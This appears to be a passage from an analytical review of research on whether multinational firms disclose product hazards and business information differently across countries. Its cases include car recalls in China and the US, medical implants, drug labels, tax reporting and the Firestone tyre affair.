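Some of the matches may also be wrong. French brands appear to follow American recalls with recalls in China most often, and Korean brands least often. But Peugeot, Citroën and Renault weren't selling cars in the United States in these years, so the French result must come from very few cars or from bad matches.

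### Safety defects and other defects

China had no official standard for grading how severe a defect was, and the American safety standards were too long to turn into a simple test, so Geng and Shi took their criteria from a brochure that the US regulator writes for car owners. They searched the Chinese recall notices for words about fire, words about injury, and names of critical parts next to words such as "cracked". They excluded notices with phrases such as "no cases" or "slightly". When they checked the results by hand, they found that about 84% of the flagged notices were safety-related and that the search had caught 90% of the safety-related notices.

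They report that an American recall had an 11.2% chance of leading to a safety-related recall in China and a 2.2% chance of leading to another kind of recall, which together roughly equal the original 13.5%. They conclude that firms pay more attention to dangerous defects. But they graded the Chinese recalls, not the American defects, so the figures don't show what share of dangerous or harmless American defects firms recalled in China.

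Judging whether firms favoured dangerous defects also requires knowing how common those defects were among the American recalls. The paper's section on car sales, which covers American recalls in 2019, suggests that about three quarters were safety-related. If that share held throughout, and each Chinese recall concerned the same kind of defect as the American one, the chance of a follow-up would be about 15% for safety defects and 9% for others. Firms would still have favoured dangerous defects, but by less than two to one, rather than the five to one suggested by the published figures.

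Drivers in China therefore missed many warnings about serious faults as well as minor ones, which makes American caution about minor faults a less convincing explanation for the gap.

### Different cars, weak rules or fear of lost sales

The statistical design controls well for differences that stay constant over time. Comparing each model with itself in other years accounts for cases where the Chinese Corolla always had a simpler interior than the American one, or where a certain model was always unreliable. The design also controls for changes that affected all models in China in the same year.

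Defects are often temporary. A supplier may make a bad batch of valves for one factory over three months. If those valves went into American Camrys but not Chinese ones, the firm would have nothing to recall in China, and comparing Camrys across years would not reveal this. Researchers would need to know which part numbers went into which cars.

Imported cars offer a partial check, since no Chinese factory built them. If different parts explained most of the gap, firms should have followed up American recalls far more often for imports than for cars built in China. The estimate for imports was about 15 points. For cars that joint ventures with state-owned companies built in China, it was 4 to 6 points lower. So different parts may explain some of the gap, but imports were far from being recalled as a matter of course. (The check is imperfect because a BMW shipped to China needn't come from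 the same factory as one sold in Ohio.)

Geng and Shi attribute the lower rate for joint ventures to their partners' political connections. This is plausible, because until 2018 every Chinese partner was state-owned and held at least half the shares. But joint ventures also accounted for about 70% of Chinese car sales in 2009, while imports accounted for only 3% to 4%. A firm that feared losing sales would also disclose less about its joint-venture cars, so political connections, local parts and fear of lost sales could each explain the lower rate.

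The design also can't rule out weak rules as an explanation. Controlling for the year removes changes in enforcement that affect every model equally, but a weak regulator might still let firms ignore American recalls in particular, which would produce the low number that needs explaining. Geng and Shi acknowledge part of this problem when they write that fixed effects can't easily control for how enforcement interacts with each model's sales and costs.

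The history suggests that recall rules mattered a great deal. After admitting in 2000 that it had covered up defects for years, Mitsubishi recalled vehicles around the world but not in China, which had no recall law. After China issued its first rules in 2004, an analyst quoted in Gasgoo's *Chinese less informed on Toyata's recalls* said that the authorities couldn't rely on carmakers to report problems promptly. Volkswagen had recalled cars in the United States over gearbox trouble in 2009, but when the Chinese regulator took up the same complaints in 2012, the company replied that the problem had nothing to do with safety.

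Shi, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle recalls performance in an emerging market*, found only one mandatory recall in China between 2004 and 2014, for defective gearboxes from Volkswagen's joint ventures, so the regulator seems to have got its way in the end.

### What sales figures add

Geng and Shi's recall regressions omit each firm's sales in China, so they can't test directly whether revenue mattered. Shi and colleagues have sales figures for 2004 to 2015, but they didn't match individual defects.

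Car sales in China and the United States were similar over the first eleven of those years, averaging 13.7 million and 14.8 million a year. Yet firms recalled about 1.8 million vehicles a year in China and 21.8 million in the United States. Shi and colleagues then compared eight global car makers with their Chinese joint ventures from 2009 to 2014. General Motors, Honda and Volkswagen sold more cars in China. Toyota, Nissan, Ford and BMW sold more in the United States, and Hyundai-Kia sold about the same in both. All eight announced more voluntary recalls in the United States and recalled more cars there relative to sales.

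Toyota and Ford were no quieter about safety in the United States, even though they earned more there than in the other country. Some difference between the two countries therefore outweighed any effect of sales, and the much tougher American regulator is the most likely explanation.

Chinese car makers recalled about 8% as many cars as they sold, compared with 23% for the joint ventures. BYD sold more than 3.5 million cars without announcing a single recall. China was BYD's home market, so dependence on foreign sales can't explain why it announced none there. Shi and colleagues doubt that Chinese brands had fewer defects, given their poor reputation for quality at the time. Foreign firms seem to have disclosed less in China than was normal in America, but more than Chinese firms did.

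Revenue may still have had some effect among the joint ventures, which all faced the same regulator. The five largest sellers recalled 13 cars for every 100 they sold, while the other nine recalled 36 (calculated from figures in Shi and colleagues). A revenue motive would produce this pattern, but the pattern depends heavily on Toyota and Honda, whose four joint ventures recalled 56 cars per 100 sold. Without them, the smaller sellers' figure falls to 18. The difference could easily come from which firms had bad parts.

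For revenue to motivate recall decisions, recalls must also reduce sales, or managers must at least think they do. Geng and Shi found no clear drop in a car's Chinese sales in the month of a recall, whether or not the defect was safety-related. Their estimate is consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 6% rise. It also covers only the recalls that firms chose to make, and the ones they avoided might have been those that would have reduced sales.

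Sales seemed to fall by 10% to 13% when the Chinese recall centre's website carried news of a safety recall in the United States, although this estimate is only weakly significant and relies on news from 2019 alone. If the estimate is right, a firm worried about Chinese buyers had more reason to hide its American recalls from them than to avoid a recall in China. Before 2012, it could legally do so by not telling the regulator about the American recall.

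Chinese buyers also paid more for the same cars. In 2013, the BMW X3 listed for 242,000 to 273,000 yuan in the United States and 523,000 to 725,000 yuan in China. Geng and Shi use such prices to reject the idea that Americans got more recalls because they had paid for better service. At these prices, each lost sale in China could also have been expensive for the carmaker, though some of the price difference was tax.

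### Official news of American recalls

Geng and Shi used the same website to test whether publicity made firms issue more recalls. They found that a Chinese recall was 4.5 percentage points more likely to follow an American one if the website had reported the American recall. When they included a separate trend for each model, the estimate was 5 percentage points but no longer statistically significant.

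The recall centre chose which foreign recalls to report. It might have picked the largest ones, or those it expected firms to repeat in China. If so, a Chinese recall could have followed the centre's report without being caused by it. The website also belonged to the regulator's technical centre, so a firm that saw its American recall there would have learned that both the regulator and the public knew about it. Pressure from the regulator would therefore explain the result as well as pressure from consumers, which is how Geng and Shi interpret it.

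Publicity could also make a recall more costly for foreign firms. *Media Bias against Foreign Firms as a Veiled Trade Barrier* finds that Chinese newspapers under strict government control were biased against foreign car makers in their coverage of recalls. In terms of the economic models above, a foreign firm might reasonably expect both that news coverage will raise the detection probability, which encourages disclosure, and that hostile coverage of recalls will raise the cost of disclosing.

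### China's 2012 rule on foreign recalls

The Chinese government released its rule on reporting foreign recalls in 2012, as part of a regulation that took effect in January 2013. Geng and Shi use 2012 as the starting point because they think firms and officials had begun to act on the rule before it took effect.

Before 2012, an American recall raised the chance of a Chinese recall by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 15 afterwards. Geng and Shi call this a 40% increase, but the reform added about 6 points, which is 40% of the later figure and more than 60% of the earlier one.

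It is less clear whether the reporting duty caused the increase in recalls. The same regulation let the regulator open investigations after consumer complaints and required it to build a system for collecting defect reports. It also replaced the token fines of the 2004 rules with fines of 1% to 10% of the revenue from the defective products, or a ban on sales. Any of these changes could have led to more recalls. The new fines might have mattered most, since firms that sold more now risked larger fines if caught.

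The timing also makes the cause less certain. In Geng and Shi's year-by-year estimates, the change becomes statistically significant only in 2015. Firms may have needed time to set up reporting, or waited to see whether the regulator was serious. But recalls of Takata airbags also spread around the world in those years, and no large car maker could have hoped to keep that defect quiet in China. Among the main safety-related parts, airbags were also the one for which Chinese and American recalls matched most often.

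After Honda recalled more than 400,000 CR-V cars over a piston-rod problem, the International Business Times reported that some people saw China's new standards as part of a plan to steer buyers towards Chinese brands. If officials did press foreign firms harder than local ones, part of the rise in recalls would reflect the government's power over firms that needed its market. Dependence on China would then have led to more disclosure there. But finding more recalls after 2012 would not show whether officials had pressed foreign firms harder or treated all firms equally.

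Geng and Shi also estimate that if Chinese buyers heard about every American safety recall, their gain would equal 2.1% of what they already get from the car market, or 46,000 yuan per person. The yuan figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point, because 2.1% of the paper's baseline is about 4,600 yuan. Geng and Shi consider their estimate conservative, since firms might also recall more cars once buyers knew.

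### Time to recall in four countries

Comparing richer countries reduces the problem of weak rules but doesn't remove it. *Consumer liability and firm responsiveness* (Majid and Bapuji, 2024) covers 569 car recalls between 2003 and 2019 in the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. It examines how long firms took to recall a car and whether that depended on consumer liability, meaning rules that can penalize owners who keep using a recalled product.

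One study of vehicle recalls used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates whether a factor lengthens or shortens the time before an event. Recalls came sooner in countries with consumer liability rules, and also for standardized vehicles that firms sold both in countries with these rules and in countries without them.

The second result looks like cross-market spillover. If Aldane sold the same ventilator everywhere, a rule that made it act quickly in one country would also give hospitals elsewhere an early warning. Those hospitals might hear nothing if it sold a different version in each country. So a firm can benefit or harm foreign customers through an engineering decision that had little to do with disclosure.

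However, the comparison covers only four countries. Those with consumer liability may also have active regulators or courts that award large damages, and any of these would speed up recalls. Time to recall is also quite different from the notification lag, because it is measured from when the product reaches the market, not from when the firm learns of the defect. If a part takes six years to rust, the time to recall will be long even if the firm announces the defect the morning after finding it.

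Majid and Bapuji attribute the timing of recalls to the law rather than to each country's value to the firm, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the revenue motive. It shows that recall times can differ between countries for reasons unrelated to revenue.

Where a product is made can affect how quickly a firm recalls it, even when no foreign sales are at stake. Muralidharan, Bapuji and Laplume (2015), in *Influence of institutional profiles on time to recall*, examined toys recalled in the United States from 1988 to 2011. Firms decided to recall toys faster when they came from countries with a poor reputation for quality manufacturing. Perhaps managers more readily believed that such toys were defective, or expected the public to be less patient.

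### Medical implants and the makers' reply

In 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices conducted with news organizations around the world. The journalists compared recalls and safety notices from different countries and found that some devices had been recalled in one country while doctors in others kept implanting them.

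Abbott, which owns the heart-device maker St. Jude Medical, told ICIJ that it sends notices to doctors worldwide and posts its advisories online. It said regulators decide how to classify a recall, which can affect the timing. Some countries don't regulate software, for instance, so a software fix may count as a recall in one country but not in another. Regulators also take different amounts of time to review a notice.

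Official recall lists can differ between countries even when a firm has told them all the same thing. Suppose Aldane fixes a fault in its ventilator software and writes to every hospital on the same day. Its home regulator lists a recall, the regulator in Brava lists nothing because software is outside its remit, and the regulator in Corland lists the recall four months later, after a review. A journalist comparing the three lists would conclude that Aldane had told one country promptly, another late and the third not at all, when hospitals in all three had received the same letter.

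But it should be possible to check the defence. If classification explains the gap, the letters to doctors in different countries should have similar dates and describe the fault in similar words. If slow reviews explain the delay, other firms' notices in that country should also be late. A letter that reached some countries months after others would be harder to explain this way, because a slow review doesn't usually stop a firm from telephoning its customers.

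Implants also complicate the question of revenue. Hospitals and surgeons choose them, and patients can't return them. A firm that warns a hospital may therefore lose future orders and still have to pay for monitoring or replacing devices already implanted. It could delay a warning to avoid that expense even in a country where it expected no further sales.

### Medicine labels

Labels are a better record than recalls of exactly what a firm told each country, because they can be compared side by side. In *The Drugging of the Americas* (1976), the American science writer Milton Silverman compared how 23 multinational companies described 28 prescription drugs to doctors in the United States and in Latin America. The companies listed few uses and many dangers in the United States, but in Latin America they recommended the same drugs for far more conditions and played down the dangers or left them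 out. The descriptions also varied within Latin America, so a company might tell doctors in Mexico and Guatemala different things.

For *Drug Labeling in Developing Countries* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined labels that American companies used in Brazil, Kenya, Panama and Thailand, and assessed whether a doctor could use each drug safely by following its label. Many of the labels left out important information. The safe-use standard is fairer to the companies than Silverman's, because regulators can reasonably disagree about what a label should say, and a label that differs from the American one isn't necessarily worse.

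These results are hard to reconcile with the simple theory that firms hide dangers in the markets where they earn the most. A large drug company earned much more in the United States than in Guatemala or Kenya, so if the theory were right, its American labels would have had the least detailed warnings.

The recall model in the previous section suggests why they weren't. Suppose an honest label would cost a company $100 million of sales in a large country and $1 million in a small one. The large country would fine it $500 million for hiding a danger, and the small one would do nothing. In the large country, the company would hide the danger only if the chance of getting caught were below 17%. In the small country, it would hide the danger unless it was certain to be caught, even though honesty would cost it a hundredth as much there, because getting caught would cost no more than telling the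 truth.

Silverman found that drug labels in small markets listed fewer dangers than the American ones but more uses. If companies had simply neglected those markets, the labels would probably not have listed extra uses. Recommending the drugs for more conditions looks much more like an attempt to sell them. The most likely explanation is that companies wanted sales in both places, but only the United States made it expensive to pursue them this way.

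The choice of whose revenue to count also matters. Like Aldane's regional sales manager, the head of a Kenyan subsidiary might have cared a great deal about sales that were negligible to head office. If he wrote the label, the company's overall foreign share of revenue would do little to explain his reasons. This could also help explain why one company's labels varied between neighbouring countries, though so could differences in local law.

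A fairer test of whether revenue affects labels would compare countries where the rules were about equally weak but the drug earned very different amounts. Researchers would need the labels and sales figures for each drug in each country, and would have to check who had approved the wording.

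## Statistical studies of foreign sales and corporate openness

Accounting researchers have figures for how much hundreds of firms sell abroad, which most recall researchers lack. They have compared these figures with how much the firms disclose, but the disclosures they study cover profits, directors and shareholders, and hardly ever hazards.

Announcing a sticking valve may force a firm to recall a product, a risk it doesn't run by naming the members of its audit committee. A firm also publishes one annual report for everybody, so these studies can't detect whether it tells some countries more than others. The size of an effect on annual reports is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on recall notices. Managers may still respond to their readers in similar ways, writing more for those who demand information, less for those who can use it against them, and more positively when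 nobody can check.

### Firms that do business in the United States

*Disclosure Practices of Foreign Companies Interacting with U.S. Markets* (Khanna, Palepu and Srinivasan, 2004) uses Standard & Poor's disclosure scores for 794 large firms in 24 countries in Asia-Pacific and Europe. The rating agency searched each firm's annual report and regulatory filings for 98 items, such as audit fees, directors' pay and quarterly accounts, and converted the total to a score from 1 to 10. No item concerned product hazards, so a firm could get the top score without disclosing any.

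The researchers then collected data on each firm's exports to the United States and its assets there, and combined the two into a single measure because firms with a lot of one usually had a lot of the other. Firms that did more business in the United States had higher disclosure scores, even after the researchers adjusted for industry, size, past performance and several other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the combined measure was associated with a score 0.22 points higher, or 0.17 points when they compared firms only with others from the same country. By a rough calculation, a firm with both exports and operations in the United States would disclose four or five more of the 98 items than a firm with neither. A listing on a US stock exchange was associated with about six more items.

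These differences are small compared with those between countries. Three quarters of the Taiwanese firms exported to the United States, and on average they sold a larger share of their output there than the sample as a whole. They also had the lowest average score of any country, 2.5. Only 3 of the 27 Thai firms exported to the United States, and the Thai average was 5.2. A country's overall trade with the United States was not significantly associated with its firms' scores.

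The score is also an imperfect measure of openness, because nearly all 98 items are either compulsory in the United States or count as good practice there. Large American firms averaged 7.5, and Khanna and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of similarity to American practice. If a Swedish firm bought a factory in Ohio, hired American accountants and rewrote its annual report in the American style, its score would rise even if the old report had contained just as much information. The firm would get no points for publishing a thorough record of accidents involving its products.

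The data cover a single year for each firm, so they can't show whether the American business or the disclosure came first. American customers may want to see a supplier's accounts before they rely on it, much as a hospital group in Brava might ask for test results. But a firm that already publishes good accounts may find it easier to win American customers. Khanna and Palepu's separate case study of the Indian software company Infosys supports the view that markets came first, though it covers only one, famously successful firm. They concluded that global competition for customers and staff led Infosys to improve its governance, and that it gained access to foreign capital afterwards.

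Separating sales from stock-exchange listings is also difficult. Earlier studies had found that firms with large foreign sales were more likely to list abroad, and Canadian managers named access to markets as one of the main benefits of listing in the United States or Britain. Some of the association with listing could therefore be an association with sales. But the association with listing weakened when the researchers included types of listing with lighter disclosure duties, so American law probably accounts for much of that association.

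### When firms choose whether to publish

The Standard & Poor's scores mix what firms have to publish with what they choose to publish. Earnings forecasts are a cleaner measure of what firms choose to publish, because they are voluntary. In *Do countries matter for voluntary disclosure?*, Shi, Magnan and Kim (2011) studied the forecasts of 1,005 foreign firms with US listings, from 40 countries, between 1996 and 2005. They found that foreign sales, type of listing and ownership were among the factors that influenced whether a firm issued a forecast. Replacing foreign sales with a yes-or-no measure of foreign operations didn't change the main results.

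The same study found that firms from countries with stronger legal institutions were more likely to issue forecasts. So firms selling shares to the same American investors could still follow the habits of their home countries. Firm characteristics explained more of the variation than country characteristics did, so sales and ownership are still worth studying after accounting for the rules. About 31% of the firms were Canadian, but the main findings generally held without them.

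*Voluntary disclosure practices by foreign firms* (Hope, Kang and Kim, 2013) found that foreign firms with US listings gave earnings guidance less often than comparable American firms, and that their guidance was of lower quality. The gap grew after Regulation Fair Disclosure. Foreign firms on organised US exchanges also gave less and worse guidance than those whose shares traded elsewhere in the United States. Khanna and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, that firms with stricter listings had higher disclosure scores. The two results are compatible if strict listing rules make firms publish what the rules require without making them more forthcoming about anything else.

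Timing may also matter. According to *Cross listings and voluntary disclosure*, firms that planned to list in countries with very different accounting standards issued more voluntary forecasts in the two years before the listing, but not earlier or afterwards. This helped them attract foreign institutional investors. They seem to have been trying to enter a market, which suggests that a firm can be more open when it expects to depend on a market than when it already does. If safety worked the same way, Corland's hospitals would get the most information about Aldane's ventilators just before the licensing decision. However, firms have a reason to publish good news when they are looking for investors and to hide a bad test result when they are looking for a licence.

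### Chinese announcements after Google's departure

Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in March 2010 and moved the service offshore, and within days China had blocked it on the mainland. Google had handled about a third of Chinese searches in 2009. Its main rival, Baidu, was good at finding local information but much weaker at finding foreign information. After the block, an investor in Shanghai could still look up a firm's new factory in Wuhan but would have trouble looking up its new mine in Australia.

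Wang, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *Panda Games*, used this event to test whether firms write differently when readers can't check their claims. They collected 11,865 announcements by 633 listed Chinese firms between 2007 and 2014, of which 4,334 concerned foreign deals. The law required these announcements, so firms could choose the wording but not whether to publish. For each announcement, they subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive words and adjusted for length.

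After Google left, announcements about foreign deals became more positive than announcements about similar domestic deals. The difference was about 14% of the average tone, or about 9% on another measure, which compares emphatic words such as "very" with weak ones such as "insufficiently". These estimates compare announcements from the same firm about the same type of event and account for year-to-year changes.

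The change in tone after 2010 was negligible at firms with foreign institutional investors and at firms followed by analysts from brokers with foreign partners. These investors and analysts could get foreign information without Google. The effect was stronger at firms with more small investors, who presumably rely more on search engines. Better foreign deals by Chinese firms probably don't explain this pattern, because they should have improved the tone whoever was reading. The published version of *Panda Games* adds that the effect was especially strong when the news was bad or the firm was poorly governed.

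Other tests support their explanation. Foreign announcements had not been becoming more positive before Google left. Afterwards, insiders sold more shares around positive announcements about foreign deals and earned higher returns on those sales. The announcements also contained more uncommon words, which would have made them harder to read.

The check with false dates is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with 200 randomly chosen dates, and most of the results were not statistically significant. But in the working paper they compare these results with an effect of 0.5 on tone. Their main estimate is 0.258, although they describe the two as the same regression. For the measure of emphasis, the false dates gave an average of 1.095, larger than the main estimate of 0.421. Some effect at false dates is expected, because a false date in 2011 still separates mostly earlier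 announcements from mostly later ones. Even so, the evidence supports the direction of the change better than its exact size.

The researchers also examined annual reports from 1,273 firms, this time with data on each firm's foreign sales. After Google left, firms with a larger foreign share of sales wrote more positive reports. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a tone about 4% more positive, relative to the average. It was also associated with an increase in the kind of accounting adjustments managers use to raise reported profits, equal to about 16% or 17% of the average.

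This is good evidence that the chance of getting caught affects what firms write. Google's departure had little to do with how Chinese firms described their deals. It made foreign claims harder to check without changing how much the firms earned abroad, which in the recall model means a lower detection probability with the same revenue at stake. Foreign dependence mattered because it put more of a firm's business where readers at home couldn't easily see it.

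The same could happen with hazards. If Aldane's valves stuck in Brava and no newspaper at home reported it, Aldane could describe its business there as a success. But Wang and colleagues measured tone, not missing facts, and they excluded announcements about lawsuits and punishments, where safety problems might have been most likely to appear. They also studied what Chinese firms told Chinese readers, so their results don't show whether foreign firms choose their words carefully to keep customers in China.

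### Tax officials who read annual reports

Foreign governments can also be among the readers of a firm's disclosures. Before 2016, most tax authorities outside the United States received figures only for a multinational's operations in their own country. About 40 countries then adopted country-by-country reporting, which requires large multinationals to give tax authorities their revenue, profits, taxes, assets and number of employees for every country where they operate. The authorities share these reports with each other but don't publish them.

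In *Do Private Country-by-Country Disclosures to Foreign Tax Authorities...*, Grant and Rego (2024) examined how these private disclosures affect American firms' public reports. Tax officials often read a firm's annual report and website before deciding whether to audit it, and the paper cites a study that found at least 36 foreign tax authorities downloading American filings. If a firm's annual report promotes a large research centre in Germany but its private tax report shows hardly any profit there, a German official with both documents might question the mismatch. The firm can avoid this by not promoting the centre in its annual report.

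To see whether firms did so, the researchers counted sentences that contained both the name of a foreign country and a word about business abroad, such as "subsidiaries" or "exports". They compared multinationals that had to file the new tax reports with those that didn't.

| Sentences about operations in | Change relative to unaffected firms |
|---|---|
| All foreign countries | Down 7% to 11.6% |
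| Countries that aren't tax havens | Down 8.6% to 11.8% |
| Tax havens | No significant change |
| Countries with strong tax enforcement | Down 19% |
| Countries with medium tax enforcement | Down 8.6% |
| Countries with weak tax enforcement | No significant change |

The most useful finding is that American firms cut more from their descriptions of foreign operations in countries where tax officials were stricter. A general loss of interest in describing those operations would not obviously explain this difference. The cuts were also larger among firms that were more likely to face an audit, at 16% to 32% for operations outside tax havens.

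Because the new rule applied only to American firms with revenue above $850 million, Grant and Rego could also compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the first had to file. Firms just above the threshold cut what they wrote about countries that weren't tax havens, relative to firms just below it. Grant and Rego also checked whether firms wrote less because they had moved staff and assets out of these countries, and the estimated cuts were larger once they accounted for this.

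One of their predictions was that firms would write more about tax havens, to make the profits they reported there look justified, but firms didn't. A count of sentences also can't show whether the missing ones contained useful facts or stock phrases.

Still, this is the best evidence in this group that a foreign reader can cause a firm to publish less. The result resembles the two-audience models, in which a firm will tell one listener privately what it won't say in public, except that here the law compelled the private report. Investors learned less as foreign officials learned more. A law that required confidential reports of product failures could also lead firms to publish less if they worried that a regulator would compare the reports with their public statements.

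The study is weaker evidence about revenue because the firms "more likely to face an audit" included not only those with a higher foreign share of sales, but also those with low tax rates, large research budgets or large disputed tax benefits, all of which tax officials look for. So a large cut by a firm with high foreign sales doesn't show that it feared losing those sales.

### Rivals who read annual reports

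Foreign competitors can read the same filings. Glaeser and Omartian (2019) asked in *Public Firm Presence, Financial Reporting, and the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing* whether this helps them compete with American manufacturers. U.S. firms listed on the stock market must publish detailed accounts, but most private firms need not. The researchers found that imports later grew more in industries where listed firms made a larger share of sales.

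Listed firms could differ from private ones in many other ways, so the researchers used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law that Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The law made stock-market listings more expensive, especially in some industries, and so reduced the presence of listed firms there for reasons unrelated to imports. The results indicated that the presence of listed firms increased import competition. Moving from an industry with a middling share of listed firms to one at the 75th percentile raised competition from Chinese imports about a quarter as much as China's entry into the World Trade Organization did.

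When users in a foreign country downloaded an industry's filings more often, imports from that country in that industry also tended to be higher afterward. Imports responded to the profit margins that listed firms had published, but not to estimates of private firms' margins. In Britain, where most private firms also publish accounts, the share of listed firms made no difference.

This is fairly strong evidence that rivals use what firms publish, which gives firms a motive to publish less. Glaeser and Omartian don't test whether firms then do so, but they cite a survey of more than 400 executives in which most worried about giving information to competitors through their financial reports. Firms can have this worry without depending on foreign markets, because a firm that sells only at home can lose customers to imports. A researcher who found that exporters published less would need to check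 whether they also faced more foreign rivals.

A firm's motive to keep information from rivals could be stronger or weaker when the information is about a hazard. A rival could learn from Aldane's humidity trial which valve design to avoid, and the rival's salesmen could show hospitals the recall notice. But the rival would learn much less about Aldane's business from a bare notice that a valve may stick than from Aldane's profit margins.

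### Why tough regulators can get more disclosure or less

Firms tend to publish more if they depend on a market that demands openness, and less if foreign readers can use the information against them. The evidence for more disclosure is mostly correlational. The evidence for less comes from better-designed studies, but the tax study concerns a threat from officials, and the search-engine study concerns readers who could no longer check what firms published.

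Strong enforcement seems to increase disclosure in some fields and reduce it in others. Car makers recalled more cars in the United States than in China, which has a weaker regulator, but American multinationals wrote less about countries with tougher tax officials. The likely reason is that the law requires only some disclosures. A car maker can be penalised for hiding a dangerous defect, but no law requires a firm to mention its German research centre in a particular sentence, and doing so may only help tax auditors. A strict safety regulator could therefore get more of the reports it requires but less of other information, including early, uncertain warnings that no rule covers.

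To test whether foreign firms censor themselves to protect sales in China, researchers could study an event that threatened those sales, such as the Chinese government punishing a competitor for a public statement. They could compare what firms with large and small shares of revenue from China published on the same subject before and after the event. They could use firms with no Chinese sales to check whether everyone had become more cautious. If the subject were safety, they would also need a record of the hazards each firm knew about, because a firm that published fewer warnings might just have had fewer problems.

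## Investigations of car makers and a blood-products maker

Statistics rarely show why a firm warned one country later than another, but investigators who can demand its memos and emails sometimes find the reason in writing.

These papers mostly cover firms that got caught, and they also lean towards certain countries. American officials can fine a car maker for warning Americans late but not for warning Saudis late, so many of the best-documented cases involve Americans who were warned late. A firm that promptly warned only Americans would be much less likely to appear in these papers.

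A memo can also be misleading, because its writer might be repeating what somebody else said at a meeting, or blaming another company in case there is a lawsuit later. The best-known memo about Firestone tyres may have both problems.

### Tyre replacements abroad

In the late 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tyres were peeling off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorer sport-utility vehicles, which sometimes then rolled over. On 9 August 2000, Firestone announced a US recall of 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of which were still in use. Within a month, NHTSA had linked 88 deaths to the tyres, according to hearings published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001).

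Ford had by then been replacing Firestone tyres abroad for about a year. Senator John McCain put the number of countries at 16 during the hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Firestone Tire Recall* (2003). The dates below come from the testimony of Jacques Nasser, Ford's chief executive, and from the list of Ford papers in Public Citizen's *Documents for the Record (Index 2)*.

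| Place | Tyres | When Ford began replacing them | Time before the US recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states | 16-inch | About August 1999 | About 12 months |
| Malaysia and Thailand | 15-inch | Probably early 2000 | About 5 to 7 months |
| Venezuela | About three quarters made locally | May 2000 | About 3 months |

The Asian date is the least certain. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison said that Ford was offering free tyres in Malaysia and Thailand by mid-1999, but Ford's papers on 15-inch tyres there are dated from December 1999 to March 2000.

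The twelve-month gap between Saudi Arabia and the United States, which senators emphasised, is weaker evidence that Americans heard late about their own tyres than the shorter gap for Malaysia and Thailand. The 16-inch Saudi tyre wasn't one of those that Firestone recalled in August 2000, and Gary Crigger, a Firestone vice president, told the House committee that it performed well in the United States. The tyres in Malaysia and Thailand were the same size as the ones Americans later had to return. The comparison with those two countries is still imperfect, because tyres of one size came from several factories. Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, made less than a fifth of the tyres in question but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999.

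Ford's North American managers had access to information about the tyre problems abroad. Public Citizen's list includes a summary of these problems for a North American review group at Ford, dated 3 February 2000, six months before the recall.

### The memo of March 1999

A Saudi dealer had been complaining since mid-1997. By early 1999 Ford was considering notifying Saudi owners and offering them other tyres, and it discussed the plan with Firestone. A Ford memo about this discussion is document 39 in the House committee's files, and the matching entry in Public Citizen's list dates it 12 March 1999.

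The memo's author wrote that Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about the plan. The lawyers felt the companies would have to notify the US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, because Firestone sold the same product in the United States. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the hearing, paraphrased a second reason from the memo, that the Saudi government would see the offer as a recall and react dramatically.

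A Ford employee's memo records that Firestone's lawyers had raised the American regulator as a reason not to tell Saudi drivers. It doesn't prove that Firestone acted on that reason. Crigger testified that the lawyers had raised a question and hadn't taken a position, and none of the three Firestone witnesses said they had known about the discussion at the time. The two companies were also disputing who should pay for the Saudi tyres, so Ford had an interest in recording Firestone's reluctance. Tauzin went a little further than the memo when he said that Firestone had left Ford to replace the tyres partly out of fear of the regulator (CNNMoney, 2000).

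The reason on record is therefore trouble with US regulators, not revenue from Saudi Arabia. That fits the size of the two markets. One congressman put the number of these vehicles in Saudi Arabia at under 6,000, while Firestone had made about 15 million tyres for the Explorer. In the economic models' two-market example, a firm stayed quiet at home because of its sales in a large foreign market, whereas here the large market was the United States and the drivers who might have gone without a warning were Saudis.

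(Whether the United States counts as home depends on the company. It was Ford's home market, but Firestone belonged to Bridgestone of Japan, for which it was a very valuable foreign one.)

The second reason, about the Saudi government, sounds more like fear that the government would retaliate by restricting market access. But this reading relies on Tauzin's paraphrase, and the memo's author may have meant only that officials would demand a wider recall.

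Ford and Firestone both said they hadn't understood the problem. Firestone blamed the Saudi failures on heat, underinflated tyres and average speeds of 100 miles an hour. A July 1999 Ford document, described by Just Auto from a Detroit Free Press report, lists similar causes for Venezuela and adds one awkward for Ford, the low tyre pressure recommended there. The companies also looked for problems in the United States, where Firestone examined 243 tyres from 63 Ford vehicles in the Southwest and found no deficiencies.

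Firestone relied on the wrong data. It judged its tyres by how many customers brought them in for replacement, and treated injury and damage claims as too few to be useful. An employee of the insurer State Farm had noticed a pattern after 21 incidents and emailed NHTSA about it in July 1998. NHTSA filed the email away and didn't reply. Eight months later, Firestone's lawyers were apparently worried about alerting the agency, even though it had already received this warning.

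Ignorance explains some of the delay but not the memo, because if the lawyers thought the Saudi failures had purely local causes, they had little reason to expect that American officials would need to know.

### The TREAD Act

The law in 1999 may not have required the companies to tell the American government. Senator Ernest Hollings complained in 2000 that firms could conduct major recalls abroad without informing American regulators. Rodney Slater, the Transportation Secretary, said that Ford should have told the government when it began replacing tyres overseas, but he was also considering asking Congress to make earlier reporting compulsory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ford's Overseas Tire Recalls Under Review* (2000). Firestone's lawyers may have been thinking of the separate duty to report any safety defect in a product sold in the United States. Offering free tyres to Saudis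 could have looked like an admission of such a defect.

Nasser promised the House committee on 6 September 2000 that Ford would report its overseas safety actions to the American authorities. On 1 November, the TREAD Act made this a legal duty for every manufacturer. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns*, the rule that put the duty into effect in 2002, set the deadline of five working days described earlier. A foreign government's decision that a recall is needed starts the five-day period, even if the decision isn't final.

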